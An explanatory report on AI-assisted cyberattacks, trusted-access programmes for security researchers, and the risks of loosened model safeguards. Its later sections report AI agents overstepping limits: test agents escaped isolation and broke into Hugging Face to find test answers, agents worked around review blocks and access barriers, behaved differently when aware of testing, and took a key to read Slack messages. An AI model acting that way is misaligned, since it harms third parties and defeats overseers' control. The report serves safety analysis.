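Anthropic disclosed in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data and extort its owners. The attacker hit at least 17 organisations within a month, according to OODA Loop. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. OODA Loop also quotes Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, as saying that such an operation might once have needed a whole team. Tenable (2025) reports that all 17 attacks came before Anthropic closed the accounts. Anthropic then built a classifier for this type of activity and added a new detection method.

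Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) followed in November and covered the group with the maximum risk score, which Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Claude did 80 to 90% of the work by itself. The attackers had told Claude they were a security firm doing defensive tests.

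Anthropic says it disrupted this campaign, but Guru and colleagues write that the group had already broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most had already succeeded against some of their targets.

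| Attackers | Targets | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Email from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Software companies, an airline, an energy company and others | Over a terabyte of data from one technology provider, and data on about 200 customers of another company |
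| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Student data from an education company, and citizens' names and addresses from a government agency |
| One French-speaking hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) | 42 political parties, media outlets, suppliers and similar targets | Access to the internal systems of at least 14, and about 140,000 records that included political opinions |

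Two of these attackers also used Claude to find or exploit unknown flaws, called zero-days. The Chinese-speaking group had agents searching for such flaws around the clock, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in one month. The hacktivist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, and broke into at least four sites with it. Google had reported an AI-built zero-day attack in May.

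In one case, the ShinyHunters affiliates went from one developer's stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Even a reviewer who opened the case the next morning would have been too late to protect that company. Account-level enforcement is therefore better at shortening a campaign than at preventing its first break-in. Only the model's refusals and the live monitor are fast enough to stop the first break-in.

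Anthropic found no use of its Fable or Mythos models in these attacks and cites their stronger safeguards. This is encouraging but weak evidence that those safeguards work, because Fable was not publicly available until June 2026, late in the period, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detected.

### Can outsiders check these reports?

Only Anthropic can see the conversations its reports are based on, and it has a commercial interest in appearing both powerful and vigilant. The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that the September claims "cannot be verified" and that the media had repeated them uncritically.

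Parts of Anthropic's report can be compared with other evidence. Anthropic published technical traces for several campaigns, including network addresses and the names of malicious programs, which security teams can look for in their own records. Microsoft had described one of the Russian group's methods in July, two months before the report.

Such traces show that an attack happened, but they don't show how much of it the model carried out. A victim's records may show commands arriving faster than a person could type, without showing whether Claude, another model or an ordinary script wrote them. The estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign is therefore much harder to verify than the fact that the campaign happened. An independent auditor with access to the stored conversations could check the estimate without publishing them.

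### Stolen keys, new identities and other providers

Attackers can use someone else's account instead of their own. Companies connect their software to a model with an API key, a secret code that identifies them and lets the developer bill them. The hacktivist searched for keys that companies had exposed by accident and ran the whole month-long campaign on them, switching from one to another. The hacktivist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

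The owner of a stolen key pays for the attack and appears responsible for it. A ban would stop the attacker from using that key but would also cut off the owner. The safety identifier offers little protection, because the thief can leave the field empty or invent a label. A sudden change in the work done under the key may be a better clue, for example if an online shop's customer service tool starts scanning government networks.

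Banned users can also return under new names. OpenAI lists this among the remaining risks of GPT-5.3-Codex, along with mistakes by the company that checks identities for it. Identity checks alone may not keep out a well-equipped attacker. Anthropic describes, for example, a Russian-speaking criminal who automated the creation of verified accounts on financial exchanges and online marketplaces.

The same criminal stole keys for several AI providers from one company. An attacker with such keys could split a campaign between Claude, GPT and Gemini, and each developer would see only part of it. The hacktivist's agents already compared findings from different models. Anthropic shares intelligence with other companies and the authorities, which can help them recognise a known attacker's network addresses or tools. Recognising a new campaign from scattered, harmless-looking requests would be much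 harder, because developers might have to pool their customers' conversations.

### The 30-day rule

Tracing misuse across requests requires a record of them. Under zero data retention agreements with some businesses, Anthropic did not keep their prompts or the model's answers. When it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it began requiring 30-day retention for both models, even for these customers. Consumer accounts already had a retention period.

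Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. The pattern is obvious in a list of the requests but may be invisible in any one of them. Detecting espionage and extortion campaigns can also require looking at activity over a longer period.

Anthropic staff may read a stored conversation only if a system has flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer has asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers reads these conversations with tools that prevent copying, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires keeping it.

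Even so, many businesses objected to the data retention rule. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) pointed out that it overrode contracts customers had already negotiated and gave them no way to opt out. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models, and privacy rules prevented banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting them.

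Forrester also noted that the 30-day period matches one in a White House order on sharing new models with the government, and suggested that safety monitoring had moved closer to "potential government visibility". The matching periods are weak evidence of a link, since the order concerns access to models, not customers' conversations. The broader worry is reasonable, because once data is stored, a government can demand it or a thief can steal it.

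Anthropic changed its data retention policy with Fable 5.1 at the start of September. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, business customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage while Anthropic's automated systems check it for misuse. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August. Customers in Anthropic's scheme still have to store the data, although CX Today reported in its headline that Anthropic had dropped the requirement. When the plan first became known, Popular AI (2026) argued in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that moving a compulsory copy is different from abolishing it.

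Letting customers store their own records solves the problem for a bank that can't let a supplier hold them, but not for a law firm that wants no records at all. It may also make investigations harder if Anthropic's staff need the customer's cooperation to read a suspicious conversation, especially when the suspect works for that customer.

The change has taken months to reach customers. Bonifacic (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a phased rollout in which Anthropic still stores this data for 30 days by default. In the meantime, eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero retention in their internal applications. The live classifiers still check this traffic, but an attacker who stole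 such a customer's key would probably leave less evidence for investigators.

Thirty days is also a short time for a patient attacker. The Chinese-speaking group saved its target lists, stolen passwords and instructions between sessions, so it could resume a campaign where it had stopped. If an attacker like this waits five weeks between two conversations, Anthropic may have deleted the first before the second begins, unless something in the first had already prompted an investigation.

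## How do vetted security professionals get fewer restrictions?

Security professionals apply to the developer, which checks who they are and what work they do. If the developer approves them, it loosens the safeguards on their account or gives them a more permissive version of the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programmes, which they divided into tiers during 2026 so that users who want riskier abilities have to provide stronger evidence.

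### OpenAI's first tiers

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with three routes. Individuals verified their identity online, companies applied through their OpenAI representative, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. According to Willison (2026), individuals submit a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processes. This check confirms who someone is, but not whether they work in security. It probably helps mainly by deterring misuse, since a named person has more to lose than an anonymous one.

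In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme would grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added higher tiers. Users who gave further proof that they were defenders could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse less security work. The model could also examine compiled programs without their source code, which helps analysts study captured malware.

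OpenAI wanted to use objective criteria and automate the checks over time, because it didn't think it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It has only partly kept to this principle, because its current criteria include an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which is hard to judge objectively, let alone automatically.

The first participants were mostly large companies. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17, including JPMorgan Chase, Cisco and the security company CrowdStrike. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the American and British government institutes that test AI models. It had set aside $10 million in credits for smaller teams, and the first recipients included the security companies Semgrep and Trail of Bits.

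GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, as a preview for organisations that defend critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the three levels of access at that point. In one example, a user asks for a proof-of-concept exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. With default access, either the monitor flags the chat or GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 builds a vulnerable test server and a working exploit for it.

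The user then asks to try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 refuses, even for the verified defender, but GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a tool and uses it to break into a test service. The middle level would therefore suit the maintainer of the image library, who wants to prove a flaw on her own machine. A penetration tester, who has to attack a client's running systems, would need the top level.

OpenAI trained the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. In June, OpenAI released a more capable version to about 30 partners, according to CyberMaterial. The new version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, up from 81.8% for the preview.

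### Removing the monitor or retraining the model

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, published on 10 August 2026, reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Daybreak is the company's name for its security products and access schemes. The two tiers loosen a model's restrictions in different ways.

Blue gives approved users the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol with a more permissive setting on the monitor. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes Blue as removing the outer guardrails, meaning the monitor's classifiers, but "removing" may be a little strong because the monitor still runs for vetted users. The model itself doesn't change, so OpenAI can grant or withdraw this access through an account's settings.

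Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained further to refuse less and do better at specialised tasks such as finding zero-days. Retraining takes more work than changing a setting, and OpenAI has to test the result as a new model. Retraining can also make the model worse at some things. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on ExploitGym, but scored lower on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI thinks this is because GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. Sol also did better on the standard version of ExploitBench, which limits the model to 300 turns, although the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600.

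OpenAI measured how often each model completed advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits or bypassing a login:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Out of 1,000 such requests, Sol would complete 15 with standard safeguards and 20 with Blue, so the guardrails alone blocked about five. The model itself failed to complete the other 980. Most of those failures were probably refusals learned in safety training, since GPT-5.6-Cyber completed nearly all the requests after further training.

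But this doesn't show that the guardrails are weak. They might have blocked most of the 980 as well, but the test can't show whether they would have, because the model would have refused anyway. A better test would be to run GPT-5.6-Cyber behind Sol's standard monitor and count how many of its answers got through.

The small gain from Blue also depends on which requests were tested. OpenAI created the test to measure how much GPT-5.6-Cyber reduced refusals, so the requests concentrated on work that Sol is trained to decline. OpenAI recommends Blue for other work, including finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches. The React example suggests that the guardrails can matter much more for these tasks. Astra's results also suggest this, since it completed far more proof-of-concept exploits with wider permissions, without a switch to a separate cyber model.

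GPT-5.5-Cyber's score shows that retraining doesn't remove all refusals. The model still failed on more than four in ten requests, and security researchers had complained that it kept refusing. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a tool that gets past a Mac's password protection to read data stored by the Chrome browser. GPT-5.5-Cyber refuses, but GPT-5.6-Cyber complies. The user doesn't say whose Mac it is or whether the owner has agreed, so the main protection against misuse is OpenAI's earlier vetting of the user.

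OpenAI therefore requires these users to make legal declarations about their work and accept monitoring and limits on what they use the model for, in addition to proving their identity. Since September, individuals in Daybreak have also had to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that makes it harder for an attacker with a stolen password to take over an approved account.

### Astra's staged access

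OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A limited set of Daybreak organisations got it first, on 3 September, and paying customers were to follow within days, with the model's standard safeguards in place. OpenAI reserved advanced cyber work for a small group of testers and planned to extend access later through Blue.

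That extension has been limited. On 5 November, Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*, reported that OpenAI was giving more organisations and individual researchers early access to Astra through Blue. But under the general rules on OpenAI's help page, Blue makes no difference to Astra's safeguards unless the user's organisation also has Red:

| Model | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
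|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

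Individuals can't apply for Red, although OpenAI has made some exceptions. The maintainer could therefore get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but would normally face the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model.

After a company is approved, an administrator has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects. In the Codex app, where it is off by default, each user then has to switch it on. The standard safeguards therefore stay in place for ordinary programming, and an agent gets wider permissions only when someone deliberately asks for them. Companies aren't allowed to build Daybreak access into products for their customers, because OpenAI hasn't vetted those customers.

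GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, has the strictest conditions. It went first to selected organisations in Red, and by default its API accepts requests only from networks the customer has registered, so a stolen key is of little use outside those networks. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, in response to a July incident in which agents in the company's tests broke into another firm's systems.

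GPT-6 Cyber's advantage in skill over Astra is less clear than its advantage over earlier cyber models. OpenAI found it better than Astra at most cyber tasks, Riley reports, while the testing company Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long, multi-step tasks. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

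### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

Anthropic began with a much smaller group, the organisations in Project Glasswing, which secure the world's most critical software. It gave them early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers.

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 followed in June as two versions of one model, Mythos 5 for vetted users and Fable 5 for the public. They differ mainly in the safeguards around the model, so the split is closer to OpenAI's Blue than to its Red.

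Anthropic also had a Cyber Verification Program, which initially offered a single level of reduced safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, the company divided the program into three tiers and added Mythos 5.1 to all of them. This let independent researchers with a paid Claude plan apply for access to a Mythos model, six months after Project Glasswing began.

Defense Access, the lowest tier, covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real. Individuals show a government ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations provide their registration details. All applicants describe their security work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, which leaves little time for a detailed investigation.

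Red Team Access is for organisations that run penetration tests or develop exploits, and it allows up to 75 users. Anthropic asks applicants for evidence that they already do this work. An established testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent credit for discovering a published vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent test report, contract or client reference. Reviews should take two weeks but have been taking longer because of high demand.

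Organisations in this tier must also declare that they run background checks, control their staff's devices and restrict outgoing network connections. The network restrictions could limit the damage if an agent tried to attack a system outside the test.

Specialized Access allows up to 25 users to test systems such as power grids, aircraft operating systems and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews every new applicant together with the US government. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test such systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, because most operators need only defensive help. Members of Project Glasswing move into this tier without a new review for current models.

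Anthropic may reject an applicant even when its identity and work are genuine. It also considers whether a government could force the applicant to hand over its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable because such a firm could pass on the model's abilities without breaking into anything itself. But assessing them requires political judgements that an honest applicant can do little to influence.

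In-house and government red teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic relies on this confirmation and doesn't describe checking each approval.

Anthropic warns that the model may still refuse approved users' requests, or its classifiers may block them. By default, the programme covers only work on an organisation's own systems and bug hunting within a software owner's published rules. A penetration testing firm therefore needs a second approval before it can use Claude for clients.

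### Giving defenders the results without the model

Anthropic also shares Claude Mythos 5's abilities through tools that don't let users give the model instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards an attack. A tool that returns only a patch or a security alert is much harder to misuse.

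Since August, business customers have been able to run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans their code. The tool lists each flaw with a severity rating and a suggested fix, and a person has to approve every patch. Customers can't ask Mythos for an exploit through the tool. Anthropic is also working with security companies to put Mythos into their products on similar terms.

This approach could help many organisations that have no security experts to vet, but the results can also help attackers. Although Anthropic intends the scanner for code that the customer owns, an attacker could upload a copy of an open-source library and get a list of previously unknown flaws. The attacker would still have to build the exploits.

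Anthropic also announced a fund of $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, after donating $4 million through Project Glasswing. Lack of money and staff may hinder volunteer maintainers as much as refusals do, because they still have to fix every real bug that people report.

### How the schemes compare

Riley reports that Google gave vetted defenders first access to Gemini 4 Argon when it launched the model in September. Early access alone gives defenders extra time, whereas the OpenAI and Anthropic tiers give them permissions that other users don't get even after the general release.

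| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | What it unlocks | What remains prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals aged 18 or over, companies, governments | Identity, intended use, account security | Finding and checking vulnerabilities, malware analysis, incident response, on supported models | Unauthorised or malicious work, and use in products for customers |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | The same checks, with separate approval and network controls for GPT-6 Cyber | Exploit validation, penetration testing and advanced vulnerability research | The same as Blue |
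| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations with a paid plan | Identity or business registration, description of work, login security | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage, election interference |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Evidence of testing work, background checks, device and network controls | Penetration testing, exploit development, imitating real attackers | The same as Defense Access |
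| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems | Detailed review with the US government, stricter device controls | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques | The same as Defense Access |

Anthropic offers individuals its Mythos models but limits what they can do with them, while OpenAI's Blue usually loosens restrictions only on models below its strongest. Anthropic's offer is probably better for the maintainer, because Defense Access explicitly covers open-source maintainers and the validation of vulnerabilities. She may not be able to get a complete exploit, though, because Anthropic places exploit development in the tier above.

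Anthropic also publishes much more detailed evidence requirements. A small testing firm can use them to judge in advance whether it might be approved, but an attacker can also use them to see which documents to forge. Anthropic reduces that risk by preferring evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register, and usually doesn't accept screenshots or LinkedIn profiles.

### What defenders have found and fixed

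Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until its maintainers release a patch and users install it. The published results are much more complete for the first step than for the other two:

| Work | Flaws found | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex Security, by April 2026 | Total not given | Over 3,000 rated critical or high, and many less serious ones |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 2 | At least 1 |
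| GPT-5.6-Cyber on a mobile operating system | At least 5 | Not reported as of August |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber on a popular database | 3, all critical | Not reported as of August |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber on an operating system's kernel | Over 400 | Not reported as of August |
| GPT-6 Cyber on Firefox | 81 rated high severity | Many, but total not given |

OpenAI's Codex Security, which scans code and proposes patches, has by far the largest confirmed number of fixes. OpenAI says the tool "contributed to" them, so people may have done much of the work. It is also separate from the less restricted models, so its fixes are better evidence that AI helps defenders than that trusted access does.

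The best-documented case for GPT-5.6-Cyber involves flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. In one, the part of V8 that speeds up code skipped a safety check when converting values to whole numbers. A missing value could become a very large number, which could let a web page reach memory that belonged to other data. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the flaw and reported it to Google, which fixed it and gave it the public identifier CVE-2026-15903.

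An attacker would generally need a second flaw to escape V8's heap sandbox, an inner barrier that limits the damage from such errors. GPT-5.6-Cyber also found a flaw that allows this escape. OpenAI reported both flaws but mentions only one identifier, so it is unclear whether Google fixed the second at the same time.

Some evidence for GPT-6 Cyber's results on Firefox comes from outside OpenAI. Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated the 81 new flaws the model found as high severity and has released fixes for many of them. The model also showed that 30 known problems were more serious than people had thought, which can help maintainers decide what to fix first.

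OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same supporting software. A working exploit can show a maintainer which bugs are urgent. But these figures don't show how many of the bugs were new or how many have since been patched.

Most of these discoveries seem to come from OpenAI's own researchers, so they show what less restricted models can do but provide little evidence of what the many approved customers have achieved. Those customers have reasons to keep quiet, since a bank is unlikely to advertise flaws in its own systems. But SpecterOps, a security firm with early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, said that in under a day the model finished work that earlier models had failed to resolve over weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose that comment for its own announcement, and the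 comment doesn't include the number of flaws the firm found or fixed.

Anthropic's August account of Project Glasswing is even less specific. The company says it helped scan and patch widely used open-source projects and supported joint efforts to fix vulnerabilities, but it gives no totals for either, which makes it hard to judge how well the participants used their head start.

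## What can go wrong once the restrictions are lifted?

A vetted user gets a model that refuses less, so safety depends more on the user's honesty, the account's security and the agent's behaviour. Each can fail, and a control that prevents one failure may not prevent another.

| What goes wrong | Example | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker passes the checks | A criminal registers a shell company as a testing firm and applies with forged references | Identity and business checks, continued monitoring |
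| Someone steals an approved account | Malware on a tester's laptop copies her login details | Hardware security keys, limits on which networks can connect |
| An approved user exceeds their authorisation | A tester hired by a bank also attacks the bank's payment supplier | Legal attestations, a defined scope, continued monitoring |
| The agent acts outside its task | An agent testing a copy of a website finds the live site and attacks that instead | Isolated test environments, review of risky commands |

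### False applicants and stolen accounts

OpenAI requires approved users to make declarations about their work, called legal attestations. These attestations and identity checks deter people who apply under their real names, but a criminal using a false name has little to lose.

OpenAI keeps monitoring users after it approves them. Requests for working exploits are routine on these accounts, so OpenAI has to look for things a genuine security tester would rarely do, such as copying thousands of customer records.

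Since 1 September 2026, individual Daybreak users have needed hardware keys, which protect against stolen passwords. The key responds only to the genuine website and holds a secret that never leaves the device, so a fake login page can't capture anything reusable. But after a login, the website gives the browser a session token so that the user doesn't have to log in again at every click. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) reports that thieves can use stolen tokens and API keys for AI services to get past login controls.

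OpenAI's network restrictions on GPT-6 Cyber close part of this gap, but they don't help if the thief controls a computer inside the customer's network.

### Why identity can't prove permission

Verifying a penetration tester doesn't establish what she may attack, because that permission comes from the server's owner and is usually narrow. A bank might let her test its website, but not its payment system, for two weeks in March. If she ran the same commands in April, she would be breaking in.

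It can also be hard to tell whose permission is needed. The bank's website may run on a cloud provider's machines and use another firm's login service, and the bank can't give permission on that firm's behalf.

A developer could ask for proof, for example by having the owner place a code on the server before the agent attacks it. This might work for tests of live websites, but it wouldn't help with the image library, because the maintainer builds her exploit on her own laptop and the finished exploit works against anyone who runs the vulnerable version.

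OpenAI permits Daybreak only on systems that users own, operate or have explicit authorisation to test, and prohibits them from sharing or reselling access. In practice, it leaves users to make sure that each target is authorised. Its list of what it may ask applicants covers their organisation, abilities and planned work, but not individual targets.

Rules like these do little about honest mistakes, such as a mistyped address. OpenAI recommends that teams specify which systems and actions they have authorised, and enforce those limits with permission profiles in the software. A profile can stop an agent from following a mistyped instruction if the profile itself is correct.

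### Known leaks and misuse

In the clearest known leak of a restricted model, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the story. One member was a contractor for Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), and the group still had access when the story came out. It had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks.

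Anthropic said it was investigating a report that a group had gained access to a restricted model through a supplier's systems. Better checks on customers wouldn't have stopped this group, because it didn't come in as a customer. Suppliers and contractors who can access a restricted model need the same account security and monitoring as the people approved to use it.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published the outcome of its investigation. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker misusing a Daybreak account. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic mentions only one case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, which concerned illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities).

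This lack of cases is weak evidence that trusted access is safe. Anthropic's report describes selected cases and ends in August, before the company opened its three-tier programme. An attack by an approved tester can also look like a paid job in the developer's records. Suppose attackers had misused ten approved accounts, and each case had a one in ten chance of being detected and made public. The chance that none would have been made public is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

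### Keeping the agent inside its task

Checks on users don't help when an honest user's agent does something the user didn't intend. The basic control for this is isolation. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run security work in an environment without access to the open internet or sensitive live systems, and to test that environment's boundaries regularly. This works for the maintainer, who can try her exploit on a disconnected copy of the library. But a tester hired to attack a client's live website needs a connection to it, so she has to rely on other limits.

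One of these is auto-review, a Codex feature in which a second model checks risky commands before they run outside the sandbox. The second model can block a command or ask the user to confirm it. OpenAI strongly encourages Daybreak customers to use auto-review instead of giving the agent full access, but doesn't require it.

Auto-review also depends on how the agent reacts to a refusal. OpenAI tested this by starting agents at the point where auto-review had just blocked them. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in a badly configured setup. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the decision.

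Astra was less reliable with other kinds of barriers, such as an "access denied" error. It looked for a way around them in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. Most of these situations were low-stakes, but they show that an agent can stop at one kind of barrier and still work around another.

### The Hugging Face incident

During a hacking test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to attack the company. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

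To measure the models' full ability in the ExploitGym test, OpenAI had switched off its production classifiers and made the models less likely to refuse. It relied on isolation to contain them, but the isolation failed.

The technical report from OpenAI and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) give this sequence of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to unexpected agent activity in its research network, but they let the test continue |
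| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing which model was behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity in its own network |
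| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

The agents were looking for the answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions, and kept trying until they got in.

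The agents ran their own code on 41 of the worker systems that process datasets for Hugging Face. They also obtained passwords and keys, a limited amount of internal data and four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets. OpenAI (2026) reported in an update to its disclosure that the agents had also accessed four accounts on other services. The company says the incident didn't affect its own customers' data.

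The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. The company's later reconstruction, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions.

Hugging Face fixed the flaws the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen keys and reported the attack to the police. Its investigators analysed the attack with an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, after the safeguards on commercial models blocked their requests. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face trusted access.

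OpenAI shut down the research model and later said it had paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring. It also expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. When staff receive one of the most severe alerts, they now have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the work.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, and that its production safeguards would have flagged the agents' behaviour. Both claims come from analysis after the incident, when OpenAI knew what to look for. Both are also about detecting problems, but staff had already seen warnings in June and early July and let testing continue or resume. The 30-minute rule addresses that problem more directly than better monitoring would.

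The incident matters for trusted access because approved customers also use models with fewer restrictions, although with some protections that the test lacked. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents running with Codex's standard software and instructions attacked off-limits systems less than 1% as often as those in a typical research set-up. Customers who build their own agents may therefore need to add similar protections themselves.

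After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found similar failures. In six runs, models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. That is about one run in 23,500, but a developer that runs so many tests can expect even rare failures.

### The follow-up test

OpenAI used the incident to design a new test. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the agent had no permission to attack. Security researchers call this kind of bait a honeypot.

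OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went after the off-limits targets in 56% of runs. Astra did so in none, but it solved the assigned task legitimately only 1.3% of the time, according to the system card. Astra still failed almost every time, so its improvement is mainly in how it behaves when it fails.

On 9 September, six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added caveats about what such tests show. The honeypot test covers only two planted services, in unusually difficult hacking challenges, so it provides limited evidence about other tasks. A score of zero doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit in real use. OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during Astra's training but hadn't built honeypots to prepare the model for this test, so the result is some evidence that the training carried over to a new situation.

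A model may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. In simulations of OpenAI's internal coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra sometimes overstepped in these simulations too. In one, when asked to investigate duplicate notifications, it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages without asking permission.

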